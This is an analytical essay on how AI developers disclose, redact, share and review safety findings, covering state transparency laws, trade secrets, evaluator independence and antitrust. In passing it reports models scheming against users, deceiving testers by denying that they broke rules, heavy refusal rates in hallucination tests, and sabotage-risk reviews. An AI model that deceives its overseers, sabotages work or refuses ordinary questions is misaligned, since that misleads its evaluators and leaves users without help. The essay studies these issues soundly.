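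Even a legally required report may not reach the people who could use it. California officials can pass it to other parts of government, but the law does not provide for warning other developers with the same problem. The public gets only anonymized totals once a year. In the Irregular incidents, the most useful messages went from one developer to the testing contractor, and from the contractor to its other customers. None of the three state laws would have required either message.

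### Why a safety finding can be a trade secret

All three state laws let a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, explains that information generally qualifies as a trade secret only if it is actually secret, its owner takes steps to keep it secret, and it is commercially valuable because it is secret. Besides computer code, a company may be able to claim research ideas, knowledge of what does not work, or even the fact that it has achieved a particular capability.

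The second condition concerns private value, which can differ greatly from social value. Suppose a developer discovers that a safeguard used throughout the industry stops working on larger models. Keeping quiet is worth $2 million to the developer, because its rivals will waste time and money on the same safeguard. Publishing the finding would cost the developer that $2 million but save its rivals about as much, so these effects cancel out. It would also prevent $30 million of harm to the rivals' customers. The finding can still qualify as a trade secret, because the $2 million makes it commercially valuable and the $30 million is irrelevant to the definition.

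The case for trade secret protection resembles Kronman's argument, since protection lets companies profit from research they might not otherwise do. But unlike Kötz's rule for contracts, the two conditions for protection do not require the information to be productive or costly to obtain. A developer can claim a trade secret in something it noticed by accident, if the secret gives it a competitive advantage.

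Redactions for cybersecurity or public safety are easier to defend, since they keep dangerous details from attackers. The state laws lack a way to weigh a trade secret against the benefit of publishing it. Hattingh gives the example of a new testing procedure so simple that a competitor could copy it after hearing the basic idea. The developer might lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether its tests were any good.

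Companies also have a reason to claim too much as a trade secret, because usually nobody finds out whether a claim is valid until a court decides, and the redaction stands until then. Hattingh said the draft bills in New York and Illinois would have let the attorney general ask for an unredacted copy of the framework, but the versions that passed do not include this. In Illinois the auditor sees the unredacted documents, but the law entitles the attorney general only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Officials may still be able to use their general powers of investigation. The auditor could object to an improper redaction, since the audit covers the redaction rules, but Hattingh doubts that auditors chosen by the developer would have the interest or expertise to argue about trade secrets.

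Hattingh proposes barring companies from redacting trade secrets that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, and giving states a procedure for challenging redactions. Both ideas have precedents. California denies trade secret protection to some health and safety data under another law, and federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public petition to challenge a company's trade secret claim.

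Waiting could make such a change harder. American law treats trade secrets as property, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish pesticide data. It held that publication would be a taking if Monsanto had submitted the data under a promise of secrecy, but not if it had done so after the law changed. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and protected cigarette ingredients, although no one had explicitly promised the tobacco company secrecy. Hattingh therefore worries that today's generous redaction rules will give AI companies a reasonable expectation of secrecy, which they could later use against stricter laws. The danger is real but limited, because a state could still offer compensation or make disclosure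 a condition of some benefit.

### Do these laws require anyone to look?

The three state laws require a developer to publish a framework and follow it, but none lists a test that developers must run. The duty to test therefore comes mostly from the developer's own promises. A developer can be penalized for skipping a test it promised in its framework, so promising less makes compliance easier.

Those promises are mostly weak. Besides the vague language about pausing development, Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unidentified risks, and all twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. They also write that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework under California's law. A company that adopted the best practice of each of its peers would score 54 percent, three times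 the median, so much higher scores are possible. The state laws do make it harder to weaken a framework quietly, because a developer must publish any important change within 30 days and justify it.

The rule on internal use gives developers more room to avoid learning about risks. They must send California a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, and LawAI observes that they can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly. The incident rules have the same problem. Their deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, but they don't require it to look for incidents. Anthropic found its three July incidents only by searching its old test runs, which none of these rules would have required. LawAI recommends that California also require developers to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting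 incidents.

The state laws therefore give companies some incentive not to test their models, as the theory of disclosure duties predicts. How much this affects behavior is unknown. New York's and Illinois' laws have yet to take effect, and developers need many of the tests anyway to build and sell their models. Customers and regulators may also notice if a company leaves out an assessment that its rivals publish. The problem is smaller under the EU act because it requires testing, although companies still have considerable choice about how thoroughly to test.

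Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, describe four ways a company can keep others from learning about risks. It can influence what research is done, control who sees the results, affect how much people trust them, or avoid acknowledging the risk. The state laws forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith, but they leave developers a lot of control over what research to do and how much of it to show.

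Ezell and Bucknall drew their categories from the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries. That history shows what companies with dangerous products can do, but it is not evidence that AI developers have done the same. Some of what AI companies do fits the categories without showing bad intent. OpenAI's failure to report the RubyGems incident kept information from a regulator, but the company may reasonably have thought that the law did not require a report. Anthropic published its incidents even though it probably had no legal duty to. The comparison is most useful for finding weak points in the law before anyone exploits them. Ezell and Bucknall consider remedies that include limits on confidentiality, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a requirement to carry out experiments. The last of these would directly address companies that prefer not to know.

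### What evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators could fill some of these gaps if they can report what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later that they should have "editorial independence", but added that companies should be able to protect sensitive information.

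In October, Reuters reported that, in contrast to their public position, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory might take its secrets to another. One of the two sources said the measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and stopping evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Reuters also saw an existing contract that can bar a testing firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

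Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

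These replies narrow the disagreement but do not end it. Anthropic's exception for new evaluators matters because most embedded evaluators will be new to the role. Even a right to redact only confidential information can give companies a great deal of control. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to explain a risk. The reporting rests largely on unnamed sources, and the positions were changing quickly. By October 8, according to one unnamed source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic had chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

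The law leaves these terms almost entirely to the contracts. Illinois' audit rule comes closest to settling them. From 2028, a developer will have to publish its auditor's report, may redact it only for reasons listed in the law, and may not make payment depend on the findings. But these auditors check whether the company has obeyed the law, a narrower task than judging how dangerous its models are. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final law does not require them. The late amendments also removed contractors from the law's whistleblower protections, so an evaluator who works for an outside firm and breaks a confidentiality agreement to warn the public probably cannot rely on them.

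More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter from evaluators that sets out minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. Better contracts would not remove every pressure on evaluators. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report, and they changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments. They stood by their findings and said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by worry that a harsher report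 might discourage developers from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident.

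## May competing AI developers share results with each other?

The three state laws don't require a developer to warn its rivals about a danger, but a developer may choose to. It then has to consider antitrust law, which protects competition, because a conversation that helps rivals prevent an accident can also help them keep prices high.

Suppose two developers could each launch a better model in March or in September. Rushing to launch in March costs a developer an extra $100 million, but a developer that launches alone in March takes $300 million of profit from the other. If neither can see the other's plans, both launch in March, because rushing is more profitable whatever the other does. If they instead show each other their schedules every week, neither can get ahead, because the other would see the change and match it. Both therefore wait until September and save $100 million each.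 If customers would have gained $400 million from having the better models six months earlier, sharing schedules reduces total wealth by $200 million.

The result is different if a rushed launch is dangerous. If accidents from a March launch would cause the public an expected $500 million of damage, waiting would raise total wealth by $300 million. Developers who want to slow down together are concerned about such accidents, while antitrust officials worry that companies will use safety as an excuse to stop competing.

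### How courts judge an exchange

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". As Holland & Knight explains, courts condemn some agreements without examining their effects, including agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output. Lawyers call these per se violations. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

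An exchange of information can be evidence that companies secretly agreed on prices, or it can restrain trade by itself. In *Maple Flooring* (1925), the Supreme Court allowed a trade association to circulate statistics on its members' average costs and past sales, which buyers could also read. In *Container Corporation* (1969), it condemned an arrangement in which makers of cardboard boxes told each other, on request, the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. A few sellers dominated that market and sold very similar boxes, so each could easily match the others' prices.

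The Supreme Court said in *United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging prices can make a market more efficient and is not always illegal, and that legality depends mainly on the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a suit over oil companies' exchange of salary data. It treated information as more dangerous when it was about the present or future rather than the past, about individual companies rather than averages, and secret rather than published.

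Companies can also exchange information through a supplier. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a July 2026 decision in which an appeals court revived claims that Atlantic City casino hotels had fixed room rates through shared pricing software. Each hotel allegedly gave the supplier current, nonpublic prices and occupancy figures, knowing that its competitors did the same. In 2025 another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), both decisions depended on whether the software pooled competitors' nonpublic information. European officials can act against an exchange of information more easily because they don't have to prove a formal agreement.

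### Threat warnings and launch dates

The official guidance closest to AI safety is about cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to an analysis published by Mondaq, the statement covered technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output, customers, costs or business strategy. In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, Congress added an antitrust exemption for sharing threat indicators and defensive measures.

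AI results range from technical warnings to business plans. The ranking below is an inference from the older cases and the 2014 statement.

| What a developer might tell a rival | Features that matter to a court | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a test that both use, or a new method of attack | Technical, with little bearing on prices or launches | Low |
| What happened in a past incident | About the past, but may reveal an unreleased model | Usually low |
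| Safety results for a model already on sale | Customers can run many of the same tests | Low |
| A dangerous capability of an unreleased model | Current and secret, but rivals can use it to check their own models | Uncertain |
| How far AI speeds up its own research | Current and secret, and helps rivals predict its next model | Fairly high |
| Its planned launch date, price or computing budget | About the future, secret and specific to one company | High |

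Irregular, the testing contractor, had a role similar to that of the casinos' software supplier, but the information it passed between competitors was about a faulty test scenario and could not help anyone set a price.

A warning about an unreleased model is harder to classify, because rivals also learn something from it about the developer's next product. The developer could reduce the antitrust risk by explaining the danger without giving a release date, though rivals might still guess it.

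A developer may be reluctant to give a competitor valuable research because it would lose an advantage, but customers may benefit if the competitor then makes a better product. Antitrust law is concerned instead with exchanges that move wealth from customers to developers or leave everyone with less.

### What developers have shared

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each used its own tests, and both relaxed some of their safeguards to make the testing possible.

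OpenAI examined whether the models followed the right instructions, resisted attempts to get around their safeguards, invented facts or schemed against their users. In its tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more mistakes. Anthropic focused on harmful tendencies, such as flattering users or helping them misuse the model, and found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than o3 to help with dangerous requests. Mint also reports that Anthropic's models were more likely than OpenAI's to deceive testers by denying that they had broken a rule.

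These results showed both companies problems they could fix and revealed nothing about future prices or launches. All the models were already available to customers, so the exchange belongs near the safe end of the scale.

The companies still had reasons to distrust each other. That same summer, Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's general access to Claude. It said OpenAI's technical staff had used Anthropic's coding tool in breach of its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

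Developers also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities that could cause serious harm. Information about vulnerabilities and threats fits the 2014 statement well, but information about capabilities fits it less clearly because a dangerous capability may also be a selling point. The members exchange this information in confidence, so outsiders can't easily judge how useful the arrangement is.

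OpenAI and Anthropic later came close to a contract for more testing, The Information reported in September 2026 (*OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*). According to Mint, the contract would have let each company send questions to the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the data.

Accounts conflict about what happened to the contract. Mint described the negotiations as continuing, as did Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Two days after Rai's article, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. This is weak evidence, because Ehsan was relaying a podcast's summary of other reporting. But The Information's original report also described a deal that the companies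 had "neared" in the recent past. The deal had therefore probably lapsed by September, and neither company appears to have announced a new one since.

Antitrust law was probably not the main obstacle, because the proposed tests covered only models already on sale. Ehsan suggests two other obstacles. A rival that can question a model may use the answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). A rival's warning also creates a written record, which could be costly in court if the company ignored it and someone was harmed. A company that fears this record has a reason to keep rivals from testing its models, much as the companies in Polinsky and Shavell's model sometimes preferred not to test.

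### The missing guidelines

The Justice Department and the FTC used to offer companies general guidance on working with competitors. Under guidelines issued in 2000, the agencies would not challenge a collaboration if its members together held no more than 20 percent of any affected market, as Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains. The leading AI developers together would probably have exceeded that share, but the guidelines also showed how the agencies would weigh a larger collaboration's benefits against its harms.

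The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. According to Mondaq's *The FTC And DOJ Seek Public Comment On Antitrust Guidance*, their reasons were that the guidelines no longer reflected how courts decided cases and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, opposed the withdrawal.

On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into new guidance. The Justice Department asked whether companies needed more help with subjects such as information sharing and algorithmic pricing, and set an April 24 deadline for comments. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the agencies as still revising the guidelines. They do not appear to have issued a replacement since.

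A company can still ask the Justice Department or the FTC about a particular plan. The Justice Department issues business review letters, in which it states whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement, and the FTC issues advisory opinions. An agency that answers favorably probably won't challenge the plan, but customers and state governments can still sue. Courts in those cases may find the agency's view persuasive but don't have to follow it. The Justice Department has also reportedly considered guidance on AI safety.

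The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection against private suits. It requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in advance can limit their liability to actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for developers that want to slow down together.

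### Who wants an exemption, and for what?

Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, were largely talking about different activities when they appeared to disagree about whether their companies need an exemption from antitrust law.

In his September 12 essay on slowing AI development, Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging, and will require government support", and a footnote mentioned government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. Three days later, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that he saw no need for a waiver for this work and compared it to airlines helping each other with safety. InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια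 της AI* (2026) notes that he did not say what the three companies were sharing. Both men can be right if the companies share only safety findings and each remains free to choose its own pace of development.

Ferguson said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption. He thought AI companies were asking for barriers to entry, and said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI company Cohere, similarly argued that safety demands could let the leading laboratories keep their lead by setting the rules for everyone else.

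This objection is strongest against regulation combined with a coordinated slowdown. If only the leaders slowed down, smaller companies could catch up, but a rule that slowed everyone would preserve the leaders' positions. The objection is weaker against sharing warnings, if smaller developers receive them too. A warning shared only among the largest companies could make their products safer and leave their competitors exposed.

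Other antitrust officials were more relaxed about safety work but also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the same years, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make their products safe. He added that genuine cooperation on safety is already lawful.

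Stanley Woodward, the associate attorney general who took charge of the Antitrust Division in the summer of 2026, pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model and invited the laboratories to bring him specific concerns. "They would get a meeting," he said. The offer is practical for a company with a defined plan to share threat information, but a meeting gives no protection against private suits.

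Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrow exemption that, according to NDTV Profit, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to secretly copy data out of a system. Khan, Kanter and Woodward would presumably say that companies can already share most of this. But unlike an official's assurance, a statute can bind private plaintiffs, so the exemption might still encourage cautious lawyers to approve a warning.

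Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that earlier in the year senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. Lawmakers were still negotiating additions to the final text on December 1, with much of the attention on chip exports to China, according to Lau and colleagues. It was therefore still unsettled whether any exemption would become law.

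Some companies wanted more than Banks and Schiff proposed. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts in November whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Almost all opposed a statutory exemption, and the most common view was that agency guidance would help. One expert pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

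### Agreeing to slow down

An agreement on pace restricts what each company may do in a way that sharing a finding does not. Amodei suggested that developers might agree on capability checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software without human help would have to pass certain safety tests before its developer continued. He also suggested limits on computing power, training methods and the use of AI to improve AI.

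Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output. If the court saw it as a naked restraint, meaning one whose only purpose is to limit competition, it would probably find the agreement illegal even if the safety argument for it were compelling.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle. The society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition when it passed the Sherman Act. In the example of the two developers, a court following this reasoning would count the $400 million that customers lose by waiting, but might not count the $500 million of accidents that waiting prevents.

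One of the Chamber's experts defended this approach, arguing that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition. Letting them do so for AI could also lead other industries to ask for exceptions based on other social goals. But the rule may block an agreement that would make almost everyone better off, unless Congress or a regulator steps in.

Companies can develop and publish a common safety test while each still decides for itself when to launch. A court would probably judge this kind of standard under the rule of reason, because a reliable test helps customers compare products. An agreement that every developer will delay its launch until the others are ready would be much harder to defend.

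Each company may also slow its AI development on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. Companies may jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of development, since antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying. If a federal statute then required them to slow down, they would be obeying the law instead of agreeing among themselves.

These options don't fully solve the problem Fudenberg and Koh described, in which a developer will slow down only if it can quickly see whether its rival has done the same. The most useful information for this is each company's current, unpublished progress, but courts are most suspicious when competitors exchange that kind of information. Developers could rely on public announcements, but these may come too late or leave out models that stay inside the company.

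Europe's top antitrust official sees competition between AI companies as a way to reduce risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Competition can help when customers can recognize a safer product and switch to it. It does less to protect bystanders, who can be hurt by a product they didn't choose.

A court may soon have to consider some of these questions. On September 18, less than a week after Amodei's essay, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, The Legal 500 reports. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but allege that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow its development. Their complaint relies on Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing" and other executives' public support for it.

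The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Executives can praise the same essay without promising each other anything, and a company may pause after an accident for its own reasons. But private messages about when each company would pause could be much stronger evidence, so lawyers may advise developers to say less to each other, even about safety.

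## How can the useful part of a result be released without the competitive part?

Most evaluation results contain both information that prevents harm and information that gives away a competitive advantage. These are often different parts of the result, so a developer can often tell its rivals what they need to know while withholding the rest.

Suppose a developer discovers that a common safeguard fails when users spread a dangerous request over many messages. A full report would describe the failure, the repair and how the developer trained its own model. A redacted report would leave out the training details.

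| | Full report | Redacted report |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | 50 | 45 |
| Developer's share of that benefit | 5 | 4.5 |
| Profit that moves to rivals | 30 | 4 |
| Cost of preparing the report | 2 | 3 |
| Society's gain | 48 | 42 |
| Developer's gain | −27 | −2.5 |
| Value of future research lost | 60 | 8 |
| Society's gain after that loss | −12 | 34 |

Society gains 48 from the full report, but the developer would lose 27 by publishing it and so stays silent. The redacted report prevents slightly less harm and takes more work to prepare, but the developer would lose only 2.5, so a small payment or a mild duty is enough to get it published.

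The 30 that moves from the developer to rivals doesn't change society's total, so it matters only because it affects the developer's behavior. The developer keeps quiet to avoid losing it, and may do less research if a law forces publication. If society would lose research worth 60 under full publication and 8 under redaction, full publication lowers the total by 12, while redaction still raises it by 34.

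Which report is better depends on how much research is lost under each, which is the hardest figure to know. The full report is better for society if the research lost under it is worth less than 6 more than the research lost under the redacted one. That is plausible for tests that a developer needs anyway to sell its model. And in Gan's model of racing developers, less capability research is an advantage.

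### Choosing who hears it

One way to protect a competitive secret is to share it only with non-competitors. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different information to different recipients. Only governments would learn how a developer builds and deploys its models, including its upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive evaluation results, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of incidents and near misses. An incident report would describe what went wrong but omit the model's design, training methods, data and computing power.

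Useful and competitive information overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A technique for making a model follow instructions, for example, is both a safeguard and an improvement to the product. Under their list for biology, only governments would see how well a model designs experiments, but rivals would also see whether it can help someone make a dangerous pathogen. From that result, rivals can guess a good deal about how well the model designs experiments.

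Governments must also be able to keep the information safe, understand it and act on it. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending some reports only to specialized agencies, such as those for cybersecurity or biosecurity, because each additional recipient is another place where the reports could be stolen. METR sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive within a small internal group. Even so, METR reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026. In May it noticed attackers probing its systems, who tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

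### What government institutes tell each other

A government that receives test results must then decide whether to pass them to other governments. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should tell an international network of similar bodies. Thurnherr sorts information into three categories, based on whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security and whether the information includes a company's secrets.

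| Category | Examples | What the institutes should do |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Standards for evaluations and risk management, testing software, definitions of an incident | Share by default |
| "Gray Area" | Detailed evaluation methods, forecasts, early research, results for released models | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Results for unreleased models, access to those models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Keep from the network, but perhaps share with a close ally |

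A pre-release test result moves from "High Trust" to the "Gray Area" once the model is out. Thurnherr gives two reasons for waiting. A leak before release could help a company's competitors, and the company might then stop cooperating with its institute unless the law required it to. A leak could also help rival countries catch up with the United States or Britain. After release, outsiders can test the model themselves, so the earlier result is worth much less.

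Waiting also takes away time that other countries could use to prepare. The framework starts from the interests of the two countries that hold the information, so it treats their lead as something to protect, even though part of its value is only a transfer between countries. A general warning to a few trusted institutes before release might recover much of the lost time, though even a vague warning would reveal that a strong model is coming.

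### Waiting until the advantage fades

Delay works well when a finding loses its competitive value faster than its usefulness. Suppose the faulty safeguard causes 5 of harm a month for ten months, after which everyone would notice the problem. Publishing the full report today would move 30 to rivals, but that amount falls by 10 for each month the developer waits. Publishing after three months moves nothing to rivals and still prevents 35 of harm. The developer's share of that benefit is 3.5 and the report costs 2, so the developer gains 1.5 and publishes without any duty or payment.

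Society gains 33 this way, less than the 42 from publishing a redacted report immediately. The developer could also publish the redacted report immediately and release the details after three months. Releasing the details would prevent another 3.5 of harm and cost 2, bringing society's gain to 43.5.

If attackers already know about the weakness, most of the harm may come in the first month, and a delayed report would prevent little of it. If the delay is counted from a model's release, a company that only uses the model internally never has to report. Kolt and colleagues leave open whether reporting should depend on a date or on a model reaching some level of capability, and whether governments should be told before other developers.

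According to Mondaq, the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, must publish redacted clinical trial reports within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion on a drug. The deadline therefore doesn't depend on when the drug launches. A comparable rule for AI could count from the day a developer completes a test.

Delay also gives a developer time to make an unfavorable report look better. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, suggests recording any cryptographic commitment to the report. To make one, the developer runs the finished report through a public formula and publishes the short code it produces. When the report is released months later, anyone can run it through the same formula, and changing even one word would produce a different code. A matching code shows that the report wasn't altered after the commitment,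 but not that it was accurate or that the developer isn't withholding a worse result. *Evaluation Cards* therefore also covers which evaluations went unreported and when each audience received the results.

### Conclusions without methods

A developer can also publish what it found without revealing how it found it. This works better for warnings than for reassurances. A rival that hears about a weak safeguard can test its own, so it doesn't need to trust the report. But if a developer says its model can't do something dangerous, readers need to know how hard the developer tried to make the model do it.

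Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom, it said, believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the unpublished questions. When asked how likely the model was to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest answer employees could choose was "<50% chance", so someone who thought it 40 percent likely would have counted as a no.

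Anthropic had already disclosed that five employees first gave other answers and that it followed up with them. But METR learned privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which made the published conclusion inaccurate, and it expected Anthropic to correct this. METR still agreed that the risk was very low. The published survey alone would not have persuaded it, but its own tests did, together with the lack of credible reports of such automation after months of public use.

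*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using hardware to make test results easier to trust. A developer and an auditor load the model, the test questions and the testing program into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, which goes into a public registry. Others can then check that the model got that score on that test, although the developer doesn't see the questions and the auditor doesn't see the model.

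Zero-knowledge proofs would go further by letting someone prove mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the model or its inputs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes these proofs as requiring too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. Neither technique can show that the test was worth running, since a signed score can still come from an easy test.

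### An outsider who sees both versions

When a test is too sensitive to describe publicly, a third party can review the details and report on it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, recommends that developers leave dangerous details out of their public reports, share them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

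METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) applied the same idea to redactions. Anthropic had written a report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, and gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions. Anthropic asked METR to judge how much had been removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether Anthropic had reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the missing passages affected any of METR's disagreements with the report.

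The cuts were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filtered its training data, how it trained its models, how successive models differed, and how its internal research was going. METR found the cuts justified and confirmed that the public version marked each one. It also asked Anthropic to summarize some of the removed evidence about differences between models, because METR's conclusions relied on it. Anthropic added some of this information without giving the sensitive figures, which showed readers what kind of evidence existed while revealing little that would help a competitor copy the models.

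A reviewer who compares two versions can see what the company cut, but not what it left out of both. The February 2026 risk report had no redactions for METR to assess, although it relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic had not published. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. Anthropic also had a general right to veto the review, but it allowed publication and removed nothing.

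METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave the companies less control over the final text. The participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could not block publication, but each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. They could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR noted the cuts only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR said its need for good relationships with companies affected which redactions it challenged, and that it had dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

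Having an outsider review redactions makes them more credible, but the outsider may not be willing to dispute them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, with a redacted version for the public. If the auditor and the company disagree about a redaction, an arbitrator or a standards body would decide.

### Trading results and paying for them

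A developer may be more willing to share information if its rivals do the same. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute reports should receive them. Suppose two equal developers exchange full reports like the one in the example. Each loses 30 to the other and gains 30 from it. Each also gains 5 from the harm prevented and spends 2 on the report, so it ends up 3 ahead.

The exchange is less attractive to a leader. If its rival's report is worth only 4 to it, the leader loses 23 by joining and will probably stay out, even though it may have the most important results. A small company with no testing laboratory has nothing to contribute, so it gets no warnings and its customers remain exposed. Governments could pass urgent warnings to nonmembers, but companies would then have less reason to join. Members would also need to take care under antitrust law, even if they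 exchanged only technical information.

Members may also contribute only trivial findings. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. In the example, a deposit of 3 would be enough to get a developer that expects nothing in return to share the redacted report, but the full report would require a deposit of more than 27. Someone must also judge whether developers are acting in good faith, which is difficult if only the developer knows what it found.

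Anonymous reports would make admitting a failure less embarrassing. But rivals may recognize a company from the tests it ran, and customers who don't know which product is unsafe can't avoid it. Kolt and colleagues would let governments see the company's name.

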